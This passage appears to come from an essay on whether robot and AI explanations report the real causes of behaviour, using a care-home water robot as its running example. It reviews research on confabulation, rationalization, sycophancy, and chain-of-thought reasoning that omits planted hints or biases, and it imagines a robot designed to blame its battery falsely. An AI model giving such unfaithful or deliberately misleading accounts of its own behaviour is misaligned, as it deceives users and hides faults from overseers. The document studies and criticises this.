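Another 382 people then rated the 986 usable answers to the last three prompts. They judged how satisfying, complete and detailed each answer was, and how much it referred to the car's goals, desires or intentions. The researchers averaged the first three ratings into a quality score.

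Of the 361 plain descriptions, 138 (38%) contained phrases that express a purpose, like "in order to" or "wait to", even though the prompt had not called for purposes. The more an explanation seemed to be about goals, the higher its quality score, and this predicted quality better than any other feature the researchers measured.

However, answers to the mechanism prompt did just as well as answers to the purpose prompt. Both scored higher than counterfactual ones, with coefficients of 0.10 for mechanism (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.14) and 0.09 for purpose (0.05 to 0.13). One explanation for the car stopping at a crossing was that it was obeying the law and keeping pedestrians safe, which scored 4.8 out of 5. Another was that two pedestrians waiting to cross had influenced it, which scored 4.78. Most explanations mixed at least two of the modes. So people like to hear about purposes,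 but they are also satisfied with a clear account of causes.

The "self-driving" label made no detectable difference to the quality scores or to how much purpose the raters saw. Gyevnar and colleagues conclude that people have no qualms about ascribing beliefs and desires to autonomous vehicles. The design supports a narrower conclusion, because the label varied only for the people who wrote the explanations. The raters all judged explanations of a "self-driving car", so the experiment can't show whether people accept talk of purposes more readily when the driver is human. It also can't show whether the explanations were faithful, since the cars were animations and had no decision process to check.

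#### From what people understand to what is true

The conclusion needs another premise, that a robot should explain itself in the terms its listeners already use. This is sensible advice about communication. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* argues similarly that people's biases and social expectations can improve their dealings with AI that explains itself.

But every premise is about people, and none depends on what happens inside the robot. The argument would therefore apply equally to a robot with a timer, a robot that assesses whether someone is asleep, and a robot that a nurse is secretly steering from the next room. Its conclusion is about which explanations people will understand, and a resident can understand a reason even when it is false. De Graaf and Malle's argument gives good grounds for preferring reasons when a robot has several true explanations to choose from, but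 not for believing that a given reason is true.

Listeners are also likely to take reasons as causal claims. In *Belief Attribution as Mental Explanation*, Ying, Hillel and colleagues (2025) investigate the hypothesis that people prefer to attribute beliefs that explain the observed behaviour well, with causality as one factor in a good explanation. If the hypothesis is right, a resident who hears "I thought you were asleep" will suppose that this thought kept the robot out.

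### Four ways to mean it

A robot's statement "I did not want to disturb you" could be a literal claim, shorthand, a fiction or an error. Philosophers have names for these positions, which they developed in debates about whether the things scientific theories describe really exist.

A realist takes a robot's "I wanted" literally, to mean that the robot has a desire just as a considerate nurse does. Hardly anyone would defend this reading for a timer. Papagni (2022), in *Explainable artificial agents*, holds that artificial agents in general lack the genuine mental states that biological intentionality requires.

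A reductionist treats mental words as shorthand for something that isn't mental, such as a number in the robot's memory. An engineer who says that the robot "thinks the door is shut" may mean only that its door variable is 0. The sentence can then be true or false, and the engineer can find out which by checking the variable.

A fictionalist holds that the sentence is true only within a story. If a child and her father pretend that the robot is a shy butler, then it is true in the game that the butler did not want to wake anyone. This is harmless as long as everyone is playing, but the resident of room 12 is not playing. The resident is thirsty and wants to know what actually happened.

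An eliminativist believes that the robot has no desires, so its statement "I wanted" is false if taken literally. The eliminativist can still use the words as shorthand, because someone who uses them that way is not claiming that the robot has a desire.

#### Dennett's intentional stance

Dennett's proposal doesn't fit neatly under any of these. Someone who takes the intentional stance towards a thing credits it with the beliefs and desires it would be rational for it to have, given its behaviour, circumstances and needs, and predicts from these what it will do. His definition requires only that the method explains and predicts, whether or not those beliefs and desires really exist. This makes the stance a decision about how to proceed, like accepting a premise for the sake of argument. A care worker with no opinion about robot minds can still say "it'll want to charge soon" and be right.

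Páez objects that Dennett never says clearly enough what counts as rational. People also ascribe irrational desires, for instance to a man who keeps doing what he knows is bad for him. Robots that run on deep learning can inherit their trainers' biases, so they may not behave rationally.

Causal fidelity raises a different difficulty, because the intentional stance starts from outward behaviour. If two robots both pass room 12 every afternoon, we are inclined to ascribe the same desire to both, even if one uses a timer and the other listens for snoring. Dennett's defenders can reasonably reply that a good ascription should also hold in circumstances that haven't arisen yet, and that these two robots would behave differently if the resident called out. How well people predict robots in this way is an empirical question, but the reply suggests that we can check a mental word by testing whether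 it predicts what the robot does in new circumstances.

The check is needed because the same sentence fits all of these positions. A designer may intend it as shorthand while the resident hears a literal claim. Papagni considers it ethical to let people attribute intentions to artificial agents as long as the agents are clearly artificial. Even then, the resident may know that she is talking to a machine and still wrongly believe that it took her nap into account.

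### A test for mental words

If mental words like "wanted" and "thought" are shorthand for states of the robot, we can test their fidelity by intervention, as we would for any other cited cause. A mental word is faithful if changing the state it stands for would have changed the behaviour.

In the robot with the timer, the only state that "did not want to disturb you" could describe is the quiet-hours setting. Switching it off would have brought the robot in, so the setting did affect what the robot did. That is not enough to make the sentence true, because "I was saying my prayers" would meet the same test if the designers used that phrase for quiet hours. The state must also respond to what the word is about. The quiet-hours setting responds only to the clock, whereas a wish not to disturb someone ought to give way when she is wide awake and asking for water.

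Now suppose a second robot has no quiet hours. It uses light and sound to estimate the probability *p* that the resident is asleep, and it enters only if the benefit of bringing water, *B*, is greater than the expected cost of disturbing her:

*B* > *p* × *D*

Suppose *B* is 4 and *D*, the harm of waking her, is 10. At 14:00 the room is dark and silent, so the robot sets *p* at 0.8. The expected harm is 8, which is greater than *B*, so the robot goes past. If she calls out, *p* falls to 0.1 and the expected harm falls to 1, which is less than *B*.

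| | Robot with a timer | Robot that computes a cost |
|---|---|---|
| State that "did not want to disturb you" stands for | Quiet hours on | Expected cost of 8 |
| Someone changes that state by hand | Off: it comes in | Cost set to 1: it comes in |
| The resident calls out that she is awake | Still on: it goes past | Cost falls to 1: it comes in |
| Is the sentence faithful? | No | Yes |

The state must also have influenced the robot's behavior on the occasion being explained. If a low battery stops the second robot before it computes a cost, "I did not want to disturb you" is false that afternoon, even if it is true on most others.

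A robot that estimates the chance of a complaint is a harder case. Most residents complain when something wakes them, so this robot will usually behave like the one that computes a disturbance cost. But if a resident never complains, its estimate stays at zero and it will walk in even when she is asleep. This robot's explanation would therefore be faithful if it said "I did not want a complaint", but not if it said "I did not want to disturb you". To tell the two robots apart, an engineer has to vary how likely the resident is to be disturbed while keeping the chance of a complaint the same.

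Some philosophers will say that even the second robot wants nothing, because wanting involves feeling something. The test does not settle that dispute. It is also permissive, since a thermostat could pass with "I wanted the room at 20 degrees". This seems tolerable, because people who hear that will expect the heating to come on when the room gets colder, and it will. How closely a state must resemble a human desire is partly a matter of choice, so whoever applies the test should list beforehand the changes the state has to respond to.

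"I thought" can pass the same test, and it can be true when a plain statement about the world is false. Suppose that at 11:00 a trolley blocks the robot's view and it registers an open door as shut. "Your door was shut" would be false, but "I thought your door was shut" would be true in the shorthand sense, and faithful if correcting the registered value would have brought the robot in. "My sensor registered your door as shut" would do equally well without a mental word. Kopecka and Such found that explanations citing the robot's own sensors or scanning were more common for HSR than for Nao or Nadine, so some people may even expect that wording from a robot that looks like a machine.

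### When an accurate belief report misleads

Suppose another robot checks whether a room is occupied by using a laser scanner just above the floor to detect legs. The resident is lying in bed, so the robot registers the room as empty and goes past. "I thought the room was empty" passes the test, because the robot would have gone in if it had registered the room as occupied. But the resident was looking straight at the robot through the open door, so she may conclude that it has poor eyesight or is lying. Next time she will probably wave, which the scanner is too low to detect.

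In *Do You See what I See?*, Thellman and Ziemke (2020) call the underlying difficulty the perceptual belief problem. To predict what a robot will do, people often need to know what it has perceived, but its senses may be quite unlike theirs and its appearance is a poor guide to what it can sense. Thellman and Ziemke ran four experiments with 155 participants to find out how people cope with this problem.

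Participants watched videos of a humanoid robot, Pepper, with a ball in one of two containers in front of it. An experimenter drew a curtain in front of the robot and moved the ball to the other container. Someone then asked the robot where the ball was, and it answered by pointing. An eye tracker recorded whether participants glanced at one of the robot's arms before it moved, which showed where they expected it to point. On average, only 38% of participants per trial made such a glance, so the sample of glances is small.

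With an opaque curtain, 11 of the 13 people who glanced ahead expected the robot to point to the old location, as a person who hadn't seen the move would. With a transparent curtain, four expected the old location and six the new one, so there was no clear tendency either way. In the second experiment, the curtain was opaque but the containers made distinctive sounds. Thellman and Ziemke report that all eight who glanced ahead assumed that the robot had heard the ball move. (Their results section has these eight looking at the left arm, which by the experiment's own logic would mean the opposite. It is probably a slip, but it affects their main evidence that people assume human-like hearing.)

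In the third experiment, participants from the two silent conditions kept watching as the robot defied human expectations, either pointing correctly despite the opaque curtain or failing to do so despite the transparent one. The share of correct predictions over five trials was 26%, 64%, 73%, 75% and 69%. Most of the improvement came after a single demonstration.

In the fourth experiment, one group read a sentence about the robot's abilities before each video, for example that it could see through structures opaque to humans. Their predictions were correct in 24 of 38 cases (63%), compared with 16 of 36 (44%) for a group that read nothing. This difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.106), and Thellman and Ziemke conclude that verbal information might be of limited value. That conclusion is rather pessimistic for so few predictions. A rough 95% interval for the difference runs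 from 4 percentage points worse to 41 better, so the sentences may have helped a lot. The improvement was significant in the opaque-curtain trial, though that was one of three comparisons.

All four experiments used videos of one robot, whose abilities were staged, and in the last one the sentences came before the behaviour instead of answering a question about it. The experiments therefore don't show how people would react to an explanation from a robot that had just passed their door. But they suggest that when people don't know what a robot can sense, they assume it senses what they would, which makes "I thought the room was empty" risky. Kopecka and Such propose studying whether less anthropomorphic explanations would help where people overestimate what a robot can perceive. In room 12, the robot could say "I look for people with a scanner near the floor, and it did not find anyone".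 The resident would then know to put her feet on the floor when she hears it coming.

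## Convincing explanations that do not report the causes

People regularly give convincing explanations of their own choices that leave out what made the difference, and listeners can't tell. A robot's explanations can have the same flaw. The resident of room 12 can't read the robot's log, so she has to judge its answer by how convincing it sounds. Designers may be tempted to judge explanations this way too, because asking people to rate an explanation is much easier than finding out what caused the behaviour.

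### Stockings, detergent and swapped photographs

In their classic paper *Telling More Than We Can Know*, the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements and choices. When asked why they chose something, people consider what would plausibly lead to such a choice and report that.

They made their best-known finding by accident, while trying without success to influence shoppers by changing the smell of clothes. Under the guise of a consumer survey, they asked 52 passers-by to pick the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. In a similar survey, 378 people chose among four different nightgowns and also favoured the right. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and virtually everyone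 denied its influence when asked directly.

In another study, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean" and "moon", then did tasks such as naming a detergent. Memorising the pairs doubled the frequency of related answers, such as Tide, from 10% to 20% across eight pairs. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. They said instead that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mother used it.

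People also credit things that made no difference. Nisbett and Wilson had 152 students read a distressing scene from a novel, and left a passage about a messy crib out of some copies. The passage had no detectable effect on how moving the students found the scene, but 86% of those who read it said that it had increased the impact. Students whose copies lacked the passage predicted almost the same effect as the others reported. Both groups may have relied on a shared belief about what makes writing moving.

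These studies have critics. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) calls the review of earlier research selective and argues that participants may have been responding to cues about what the experimenters expected. It also objects to treating agreement between participants and outsiders as evidence that participants lack access to their own thinking. This objection is fair because the two groups would also agree if the obvious cause were the real one. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that the stocking study doesn't discredit introspection, because the position of the stockings was a cause of the decision process, not part of it.

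A shopper may know exactly what she was thinking as she compared the stockings and still give an explanation that lacks causal fidelity, because it omits what decided her choice. Nisbett and Wilson deliberately looked for situations in which people would be wrong, so their studies do not show how often this happens in everyday life. They also accept that people often name the right cause when it is both noticeable and plausible.

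The stocking study compares groups, so it can't show which individuals gave a wrong explanation. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) found a way to identify them. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

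Participants noticed at once in only 46 of the 354 trials (13%) in which the face they had chosen was swapped for another. Including those who said afterwards that they had noticed, the figure was at most 26%. The rest explained a choice they had not made. Some cited features that only the wrong face had, though others cited features that only their original choice had. *Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall et al., 2010) found the same effect with jam and tea. Participants detected no more than a third of the swaps overall, and no more than half even when the jams were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

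Three raters scored the explanations for emotion, detail and certainty without knowing which ones followed a swap. They found no difference between explanations of real choices and explanations of choices people had never made. This is the most important result for anyone judging explanations, because a listener who relied on these signs would have accepted both.

Philosophers call such explanations confabulations. Stammers (2018), in *Confabulation, Explanation, and the Pursuit of Resonant Meaning*, follows earlier writers in defining a confabulation as a sincere explanation that is not grounded in evidence. An explanation of a choice is grounded in evidence if it identifies the processes that led to the choice, which is close to causal fidelity. A confabulation can still happen to be true. Stammers discusses Martha, a woman with dementia who is in a care home but believes she is entertaining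 guests at home. She tries to serve coffee, can't work the pot, and declares that everyone has already had some. They have, but the researchers who observed her concluded that she said so because she couldn't work the pot, not because she remembered.

Whether a robot can be sincere is doubtful, so "rationalization" is a safer word for a robot's explanations of this kind.

### Teaching a machine to rationalize

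Some researchers have built rationalization into a machine on purpose. Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017), in *Rationalization*, worked with the arcade game Frogger, in which a frog has to cross a road and a river. Their aim was for a game-playing program to explain each move as a human player would. The method had three steps:

1. Twelve people played the game while thinking aloud, then matched their remarks to particular moves. This produced 225 pairs of moves and remarks.
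2. The researchers turned the remarks into a grammar, a set of rules for generating similar sentences to suit a given move in a given situation.
3. They used these sentences to train a neural network of a type developed for translating between languages. Its input was the state of the game before a move, the move, and the state afterwards. Its output was a sentence.

The network received no information about how the program had chosen the move. A sentence counted as accurate if it matched the one the grammar would have produced. By this measure, the network's accuracy on three maps was 78%, 69% and 80%, compared with 17% to 20% for a method that always used the most common kind of sentence. The score therefore measures how well the network imitated the players' explanations, and even a perfect score would not have been evidence of causal fidelity.

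To find out whether people liked these explanations, the researchers asked 53 adults to imagine sheltering under a dome and depending on robots to bring them food. Participants watched videos of three robots that behaved identically but explained themselves differently. One gave rationalizations, such as needing to wait patiently for a gap. Another only announced its moves, as in "I will move right", and the third gave the numerical value its program assigned to each option. When participants ranked the robots by satisfaction, the rationalizing robot received the most first-place rankings, the announcing robot the most second-place rankings, and the numerical robot the most third-place rankings. All three differences were statistically significant.

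The rationalizing robot's sentences reflected what human players had been thinking, yet participants said that it told them what it was doing and why, and one felt able to get into its mind. The study shows that people prefer a human-sounding reason to a bare announcement or a number. It can't show whether they would prefer a rationalization to a faithful explanation in plain words, because none of the three robots gave such an explanation. Ehsan and colleagues left it to future work to find out how inaccurate a rationalization could become before people lost confidence in the robot.

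This technique is now outdated because a general-purpose language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text, can produce similar sentences without anyone recording players or writing a grammar. This makes rationalization much easier to build, including by accident.

### The robot that had eaten with its friends

A recent experiment seems to favour plausible explanations. Lebrun, Bartneck and Vonasch (2026), in *Plausible Explanations Reduce Phantom Cost Perception in HRI*, studied phantom costs, the hidden motives and risks that people imagine when an offer seems too generous. Each participant read about a stranger, either a person or a small humanoid Nao robot, who offered them a cookie. In half the cases, the stranger also offered two dollars for eating it. The explanation was always that the stranger had been eating with friends and there were cookies left over.

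The researchers recruited 321 Americans and analysed answers from 292. Participants said whether they would eat the cookie, judged the stranger's intentions, and then rated from 1 to 7 how plausible it was that such a stranger had just eaten cookies with friends. The average rating was 5.45 for the person and 2.75 for the robot. The more plausible people found the story, the less they suspected bad intentions, the more they trusted the stranger and the more willing they were to eat the cookie. The link between plausibility and suspicion was stronger for the robot than for the person.

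Lebrun and colleagues conclude that robots should give explanations that are both sufficient and plausible. However, they acknowledge that they measured plausibility without varying it, and the order of the questions leaves the direction of the effect unclear. Participants who had already decided that the robot meant well may have rated its explanation as more plausible.

The experiment did not vary whether the explanation was true, and the robot's story is almost certainly false, since a Nao cannot eat. Participants who found it plausible still tended to trust the robot more. The results support a warning against explanations that sound absurd coming from a robot, such as a story about dinner with friends, but they give no evidence that a plausible explanation is faithful.

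### What a language model bases its answer on

Suppose the water robot's controller makes the decisions and a separate language model words the replies. The model might use the controller's log, which records that quiet hours kept the robot out. It might instead use a general fact about care homes, such as that residents often rest after lunch. Or it might just agree with what the resident seems to believe, a tendency that researchers call sycophancy.

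If the log shows quiet hours and a full battery, and the resident asks "why didn't you come in, is your battery low?", the three sources lead to different answers. An engineer can find out which one the model is using by editing the log to show a low battery and no quiet hours, then asking again.

| What the model uses | Answer with the original log | Answer with the edited log |
|---|---|---|
| The log | "No, it is quiet hours" | "Yes, my battery is low" |
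| General knowledge | "No, I did not want to disturb you" | "No, I did not want to disturb you" |
| The resident's suggestion | "Yes, my battery is low" | "Yes, my battery is low" |

With the edited log, the first and third models give the same correct answer, so a test that only counted correct answers in that situation would not tell them apart. They differ in whether the answer changes with the log. One comparison isn't enough to show this, because a language model can give different answers to the same input. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) therefore argues that tests of faithfulness should allow for this variation instead of treating a single answer as decisive. It also notes that removing a comma can unexpectedly change a model's output. The engineer should ask many times with each log, and include harmless edits to see how much the answers vary when nothing relevant has changed.

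*Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that uses only an agent's observed behaviour, so it works when there is no log to read. It fits a simple model to the observed situations and actions, and a language model turns this into an explanation. Human evaluators and language models judged the explanations more correct and easier to understand than those of competing methods, and people who read them predicted the agent's actions more accurately. The method is better than guessing from general knowledge, but like the intentional stance, it starts from outward behaviour, so it can't tell apart two robots that have always behaved identically.

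#### Do a model's stated reasons match what drove its output?

If the language model also makes the decision, its processing is part of the cause. Researchers often test its stated reasons by planting a hint. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes a version in which a model answers a multiple-choice question, then is given it again with a note that a Stanford professor favours a different option. If the model switches to that option, the hint evidently influenced the answer, and researchers can check whether the written reasoning mentions it.

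The paper argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. This is partly right, since the hint may have led the model to a good argument that then determined its answer. But the hint is the only difference between the two questions, so leaving it out is a serious flaw for anyone who wants to know why the answer changed.

Models can also give unfaithful explanations without a planted hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that leading models, when asked naturally worded questions, sometimes justified answers that reflected a systematic bias without mentioning the bias. Models trained to reason at length before answering were generally more faithful, but not always. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a similar finding for three such models, though that study used only one type of hint and one set of questions.

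*Walk the Talk?* (2025) uses a method closer to the intervention test for robots. It identifies which concepts in a question most affect a model's answer and compares them with the concepts the model cites. Tests on three language models found plausible but unfaithful explanations, which the paper warns can make users overconfident.

The most favourable results come from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), which tested whether a model's explanation of one decision helps other language models predict what it will do in similar cases. The explanations improved the accuracy of predictions for every model tested, by between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points. For the best models, they corrected roughly a third of the predictions that would otherwise have been wrong. The explanations therefore contain information about how the models decide, but most of the errors remained. In one example,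 a model explained its decision about whether a car should swerve to avoid pedestrians. When the researchers swapped the pedestrians' genders, the model chose to swerve, contrary to its explanation.

#### Evidence from machines that move

Written reasoning can influence a robot's actions without fully determining them. In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) found that when a wrong instruction lowered a robot arm's success rate in simulated tasks, correct reasoning recovered 47.8 percentage points but left the rate 38 points below normal.

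*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* gives evidence from self-driving cars that a system's stated reasoning can be only loosely connected to its actions. It distinguishes functional reasoning, which improves a system's performance, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the system chose its action. On 200 samples, it compares a driving model before and after a round of reward-based training, with an annotator judging whether the reasoning fitted the scene. After training, the car's planned path often came closer to a human driver's even when the reasoning had not changed or had become worse, so better driving is poor evidence of better explanations.

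The researchers then trained a model to make its reasoning consistent with the scene, with itself and with the car's path. This improved their measure of faithfulness by 4% over a leading method that only matches reasoning to actions, and by 18% over training for accurate paths alone. The measure covers only the weaker kind of faithfulness, which doesn't require the reasoning to influence the path. The result was stronger on artificially altered images of rare situations, where the new model was 1.6 times as responsive to the changes as a leading model.

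### Is rationalization good enough?

Ehsan and colleagues offer three arguments for rationalization. It is easy for non-experts to understand, and it is fast enough for people and machines to work together in real time. People also rationalize, and we still accept their explanations as giving some insight into their minds.

The essay *Confabulation* suggests that mistaken explanations have further benefits for humans. Someone who gives a mistaken reason for a choice can still maintain a coherent picture of herself, and the values she cites may guide her later actions. Stating her reasons also lets other people challenge them.

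The argument that rationalizations are easier to understand is strongest for a learned controller, whose real causes may be millions of numbers that mean nothing to a resident. It is weak for the robot with the timer, because "it is quiet hours" is as easy to understand as "I did not want to disturb you". The Frogger study compared rationalizations only with bare announcements and numbers, which may have made them look better.

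Speed is no longer a good reason to accept explanations that don't report the causes, at least for robots with readable records. HEXAR, which uses separate explainers for different parts of a robot, was both faster and more accurate than a single language model reading all the logs.

The comparison with people overlooks that a robot's designers can record what happened and let the robot consult the record, whereas the shopper who chose the stockings on the right could not look up what had influenced her. We tolerate confabulation in people partly because we have no practical alternative. If nobody can find the cause of a robot's behaviour, the robot can say so, or say that it is only offering a likely reason.

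The main objection is that rationalization hides faults. *Confabulation* gives the example of a manager who prefers one job candidate, Tim, to another, Arya, because of an unconscious ethnic bias. The manager sincerely but wrongly says that Tim is more confident and experienced. This explanation makes the bias harder to detect because it sounds like what a fair manager would say.

The same thing could happen in the care home. Suppose a faulty sensor registers the open door of room 12 as shut every morning, so the robot does not go in. If the robot says "I did not want to disturb you", the resident may be touched and trust it more, even though the fault makes it less trustworthy. The staff will also have no reason to call an engineer. If it says "my sensor registered your door as shut", someone can check the door and discover the fault.

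If a manager says that one candidate has more experience than another, colleagues can check the two CVs and challenge the claim. A resident usually has no comparable way to check what a robot says about its own workings, so stating reasons openly helps less. The problem could get worse if developers train a language model on listeners' ratings, because a convincing rationalization would get the same reward as an equally convincing true explanation, and more than a true one that sounded odd.

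A rationalization can still be useful if nobody mistakes it for a report of the causes. A robot in a game could narrate its moves in the voice of a nervous frog, and a museum robot could tell visitors why a person might take the route it has just taken. A rationalization becomes a problem when the robot gives it as an answer to a question about what happened.

### When is an unfaithful explanation a lie?

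An unfaithful explanation can mislead people without being a lie. In *Can a Robot Lie?*, Kneer (2021) lists three features that philosophers often consider typical of lying: the statement is false, the speaker believes it is false, and the speaker intends to deceive. Philosophers dispute the first in particular, because someone who means to say something false may say something true by mistake.

Kneer tested whether people apply this idea to robots. He gave 333 Americans a story about Ken, a hotel receptionist described as either an experienced employee or an advanced robot. Ken thinks that the manager is in her office and does not want to be disturbed, so he tells a guest that she is not in the hotel. The manager is in her office in one version of the story, but in the other she has left the hotel without Ken's knowledge, so his statement is accidentally true.

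| | Human Ken | Robot Ken |
|---|---|---|
| Said Ken lied, statement false | 92% | 92% |
| Said Ken lied, statement accidentally true | 75% | 64% |

The difference in the second row was not statistically significant. In all four versions, about three quarters or more of the participants said that Ken intended to deceive the guest. Participants also blamed the robot about as much as the human.

The story states what Ken thinks, so participants did not have to decide whether a robot can think. The experiment shows that people are willing to call a robot a liar once they accept that it believes one thing and says another. It doesn't show that any actual robot meets that description. Kneer acknowledges that robots may lack intentions in the demanding sense some philosophers require.

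For a real robot, the answer depends on how it came to say something false. Consider three robots that all tell the resident "my battery is low" when the battery is at 60%:

- The first has a faulty gauge that reads 15%. It is mistaken about its battery, and neither the robot nor its designers are deceiving anyone.
- The second has a language model with no access to the log, which guesses. Nothing in the model registers that the battery is charged, so this resembles confabulation more than lying.
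- The third has a program that reads "quiet hours" in the log and blames the battery anyway, because its designers found that residents argue less about batteries. This is the closest to a lie, since the system holds the right answer and the designers chose the wrong one for its effect on the listener.

The second case is probably the most common and is the hardest to judge. The robot does not lie when it guesses at the causes of its behaviour. But if the care home knows the robot is guessing and lets it answer "why?" as though it were reporting those causes, the care home is deceiving residents about where the explanations come from. If the care home doesn't know, it is at least careless, given how often language models' explanations prove unfaithful in tests.

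The third robot could also give an accidentally true explanation, as in one of Kneer's versions. Suppose a low battery does stop it one afternoon and it says so, but it was programmed to blame the battery whatever the log contained. The explanation names the right cause, yet many people would still call it dishonest if they knew about the programming. Checking explanations against causes will therefore miss some deception unless the tests include days when the convenient answer is wrong.

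People readily blame robots, and Kneer warns that if they hold a robot responsible for lying, they may judge the humans who use it to deceive too leniently. He cites experiments in which this happened. A resident who discovers that the battery was never low may be angry with the robot, when she should complain to whoever decided what it would say.

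## Relevance to the person who asked

A robot that truthfully reports an accurate log can still give a useless answer. If the resident of room 12 asks why the robot passed her room and it replies "one of my entry conditions failed", the answer is true. But it would be true whenever the robot passed any room, so she learns nothing she couldn't see for herself.

The reply lacks explainee relevance because it doesn't answer this person's question in terms she can use. Relevance is easy to confuse with simplicity, politeness and satisfaction. The robot's reply is simple, and starting it with "I'm so sorry" would make it polite, but she still wouldn't know what had happened to her water. Satisfaction is how she feels about the answer. She may be furious to learn that a rule keeps the robot out, even though that answers her question, or content with a kind remark that explains nothing.

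### Why this rather than that?

In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of philosophy and psychology, Tim Miller stresses that explanations are contrastive. People want to know why one thing happened instead of another thing, which he calls the foil. A relevant answer identifies what made the difference between the two.

Miller illustrates this with an imaginary program that classifies pictures of arthropods, the group that includes insects and spiders. A user asks why it labelled a picture as a spider instead of a beetle, and it answers that the animal has eight legs, whereas beetles have six. The user objects that an octopus can have eight legs too. Leg count doesn't distinguish a spider from an octopus, so the program replies that it only classifies arthropods. It is explaining the same label both times, but the foil has changed from a beetle to an octopus.

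The resident's question also has several possible foils, which she may not say aloud. Suppose staff can switch off quiet hours for a single room, and did so for room 14 at 13:30.

| What the resident wants to know | What made the difference |
|---|---|
| Why did it go past, when it came in at 11:00? | Quiet hours are on now and were off then |
| Why did it go past my room, when it went into room 14? | Staff switched off quiet hours for room 14 only |
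| Why did it go past without telling me? | Its program has no instruction to notify anyone when it passes |

"It is quiet hours" answers only the question about 11:00. If she has just watched the robot go into room 14, the answer will sound like an excuse. If she is annoyed that the robot ignored her, it doesn't address her complaint, because the robot could have stayed outside and still shown her a message on its screen.

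When the foil is something the robot did on another occasion, a program can look for the answer by comparing the two occasions. Between 11:00 and 14:00, the battery fell from, say, 85% to 60%, and quiet hours came on. The robot still would not have come in if the battery had been restored to 85%, but it would have if quiet hours had been switched off, so only quiet hours explain the difference.

Finding out which foil the person has in mind is harder. The wording sometimes shows this. *Personalized causal explanations of a robot's behavior* (Galeas, Bensch and colleagues, 2025) compares "Why did my father Alberto have meat today?" with the same question ending in "today again". The extra word suggests that the speaker is comparing today's meal with yesterday's. If there is no such clue, the robot can ask what the person means, but this adds a turn to the conversation.

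An explanation can sound complete and still miss a foil, an alternative the listener may have in mind. In *Explaining Agent Intentions*, Montese (2026) imagines a self-driving car that is about to change lanes but brakes hard when another vehicle cuts in. She would like the car to explain that it put safety ahead of changing lanes. That tells a passenger why the car stopped instead of moving over, but not why it braked hard instead of slowing gently. Montese lists slowing gently as an alternative, and it may be the one the passenger wants to know about.

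### Choosing among true causes

Even after the robot has identified the foil, it usually has more causes to choose from than the listener wants to hear. Miller's survey finds that people rarely expect a complete cause. They select one or two causes from a sometimes infinite number, and their biases affect the choice. It also finds that statistics make unsatisfying explanations unless a cause accompanies them. "I pass most rooms at this time of day" may be true, but the resident will still want to know why.

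The philosopher Paul Grice described the expectations people bring to conversation as four maxims. Quantity means saying as much as the other person needs and no more, and quality means saying only what you believe and have evidence for. Relation means being relevant, and manner means being clear, brief and orderly. Montese considers following these maxims one of two fundamental properties of any system that explains itself. The other is selecting and presenting causes. For a robot, quality is close to causal fidelity, and the other three maxims are mostly about relevance.

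The maxims also describe what listeners infer. People expect a speaker to say enough, so when a robot doesn't mention other causes, they infer that there were none worth mentioning.

How much a robot should explain depends on what the listener already knows. Wang and colleagues propose that a household robot keep a list for each user of which actions that person expects to follow which. If the robot's next action isn't on the list, the robot explains it and then adds it. A user who told the robot to clean the kitchen knows why it is heading there, but her housemate may not, so the robot would explain itself only to the housemate. This is a simple way to avoid repetition, but it assumes that people remember everything after one explanation. The researchers built a prototype but didn't test it on users.

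They also propose a way to decide what an explanation should include. The robot collects the conditions that led to its action, including those it inherits from its larger goals. It then adds its next steps, up to the first one that changes any of those conditions. In the kitchen example, the robot would say that the dishwasher is closed and that it is going to open it, without mentioning any later steps. Their survey supports leaving those steps out. Adding one redundant action to the key circumstances lowered the average usefulness rating from 4.4 to 4.1 out of 5, and explanations that listed the robot's intentions at length averaged only 3.3.

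The listener, like the robot, has to decide what to do next. A thirsty resident has to choose between waiting and ringing for a nurse, and an answer that helps her choose is more relevant to her than one that doesn't.

### One log, three answers

Galeas and colleagues built a robot that keeps a causal log. Each row contains an event, the events that caused it and links to the rows where those earlier events appear. A simplified log for the water robot might look like this:

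| Row | Time | Event | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13:00 | Quiet hours on in all rooms | Daily schedule |
| 2 | 13:30 | Quiet hours off in room 14 | Staff, using the tablet |
| 3 | 14:00 | Door of room 12 open | Sensor reading |
| 4 | 14:00 | Battery at 60% | Sensor reading |
| 5 | 14:00 | Went past room 12 | Row 1 |
| 6 | 14:02 | Went into room 14 | Row 2, row 4 and an open door |

The resident, a nurse and a technician all ask, "Why didn't you go into room 12?"

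The resident moved in yesterday and doesn't know about quiet hours. She is comparing this afternoon with this morning, when the robot brought her water, and she needs to know whether to wait. The robot could say, "I stay out of rooms between one and three, during quiet hours. I can bring water after three, or you can ring for a nurse."

The nurse knows about quiet hours, but she has just seen the robot go into room 14 and is worried that the resident isn't drinking enough. A good answer for her is, "Quiet hours are off in room 14 but still on in room 12. You can switch them off on the tablet."

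The technician is following up a complaint that the robot skips rooms, and has to find out whether a part is broken. He needs to hear, "Quiet hours were on, from the 13:00 schedule. The door registered as open and the battery was at 60%, so neither stopped me." Mentioning the door and the battery doesn't make the explanation less precise, because the robot says they weren't causes.

All three answers are faithful, because each gives quiet hours as the reason the robot stayed out of room 12, but they are not interchangeable. The resident's version would tell the nurse what she already knows and leave room 14 unexplained. The technician's version would leave the resident unsure what it had to do with her glass of water. "One of my entry conditions failed" is equally true but would not help any of the three people.

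### What people prefer to hear

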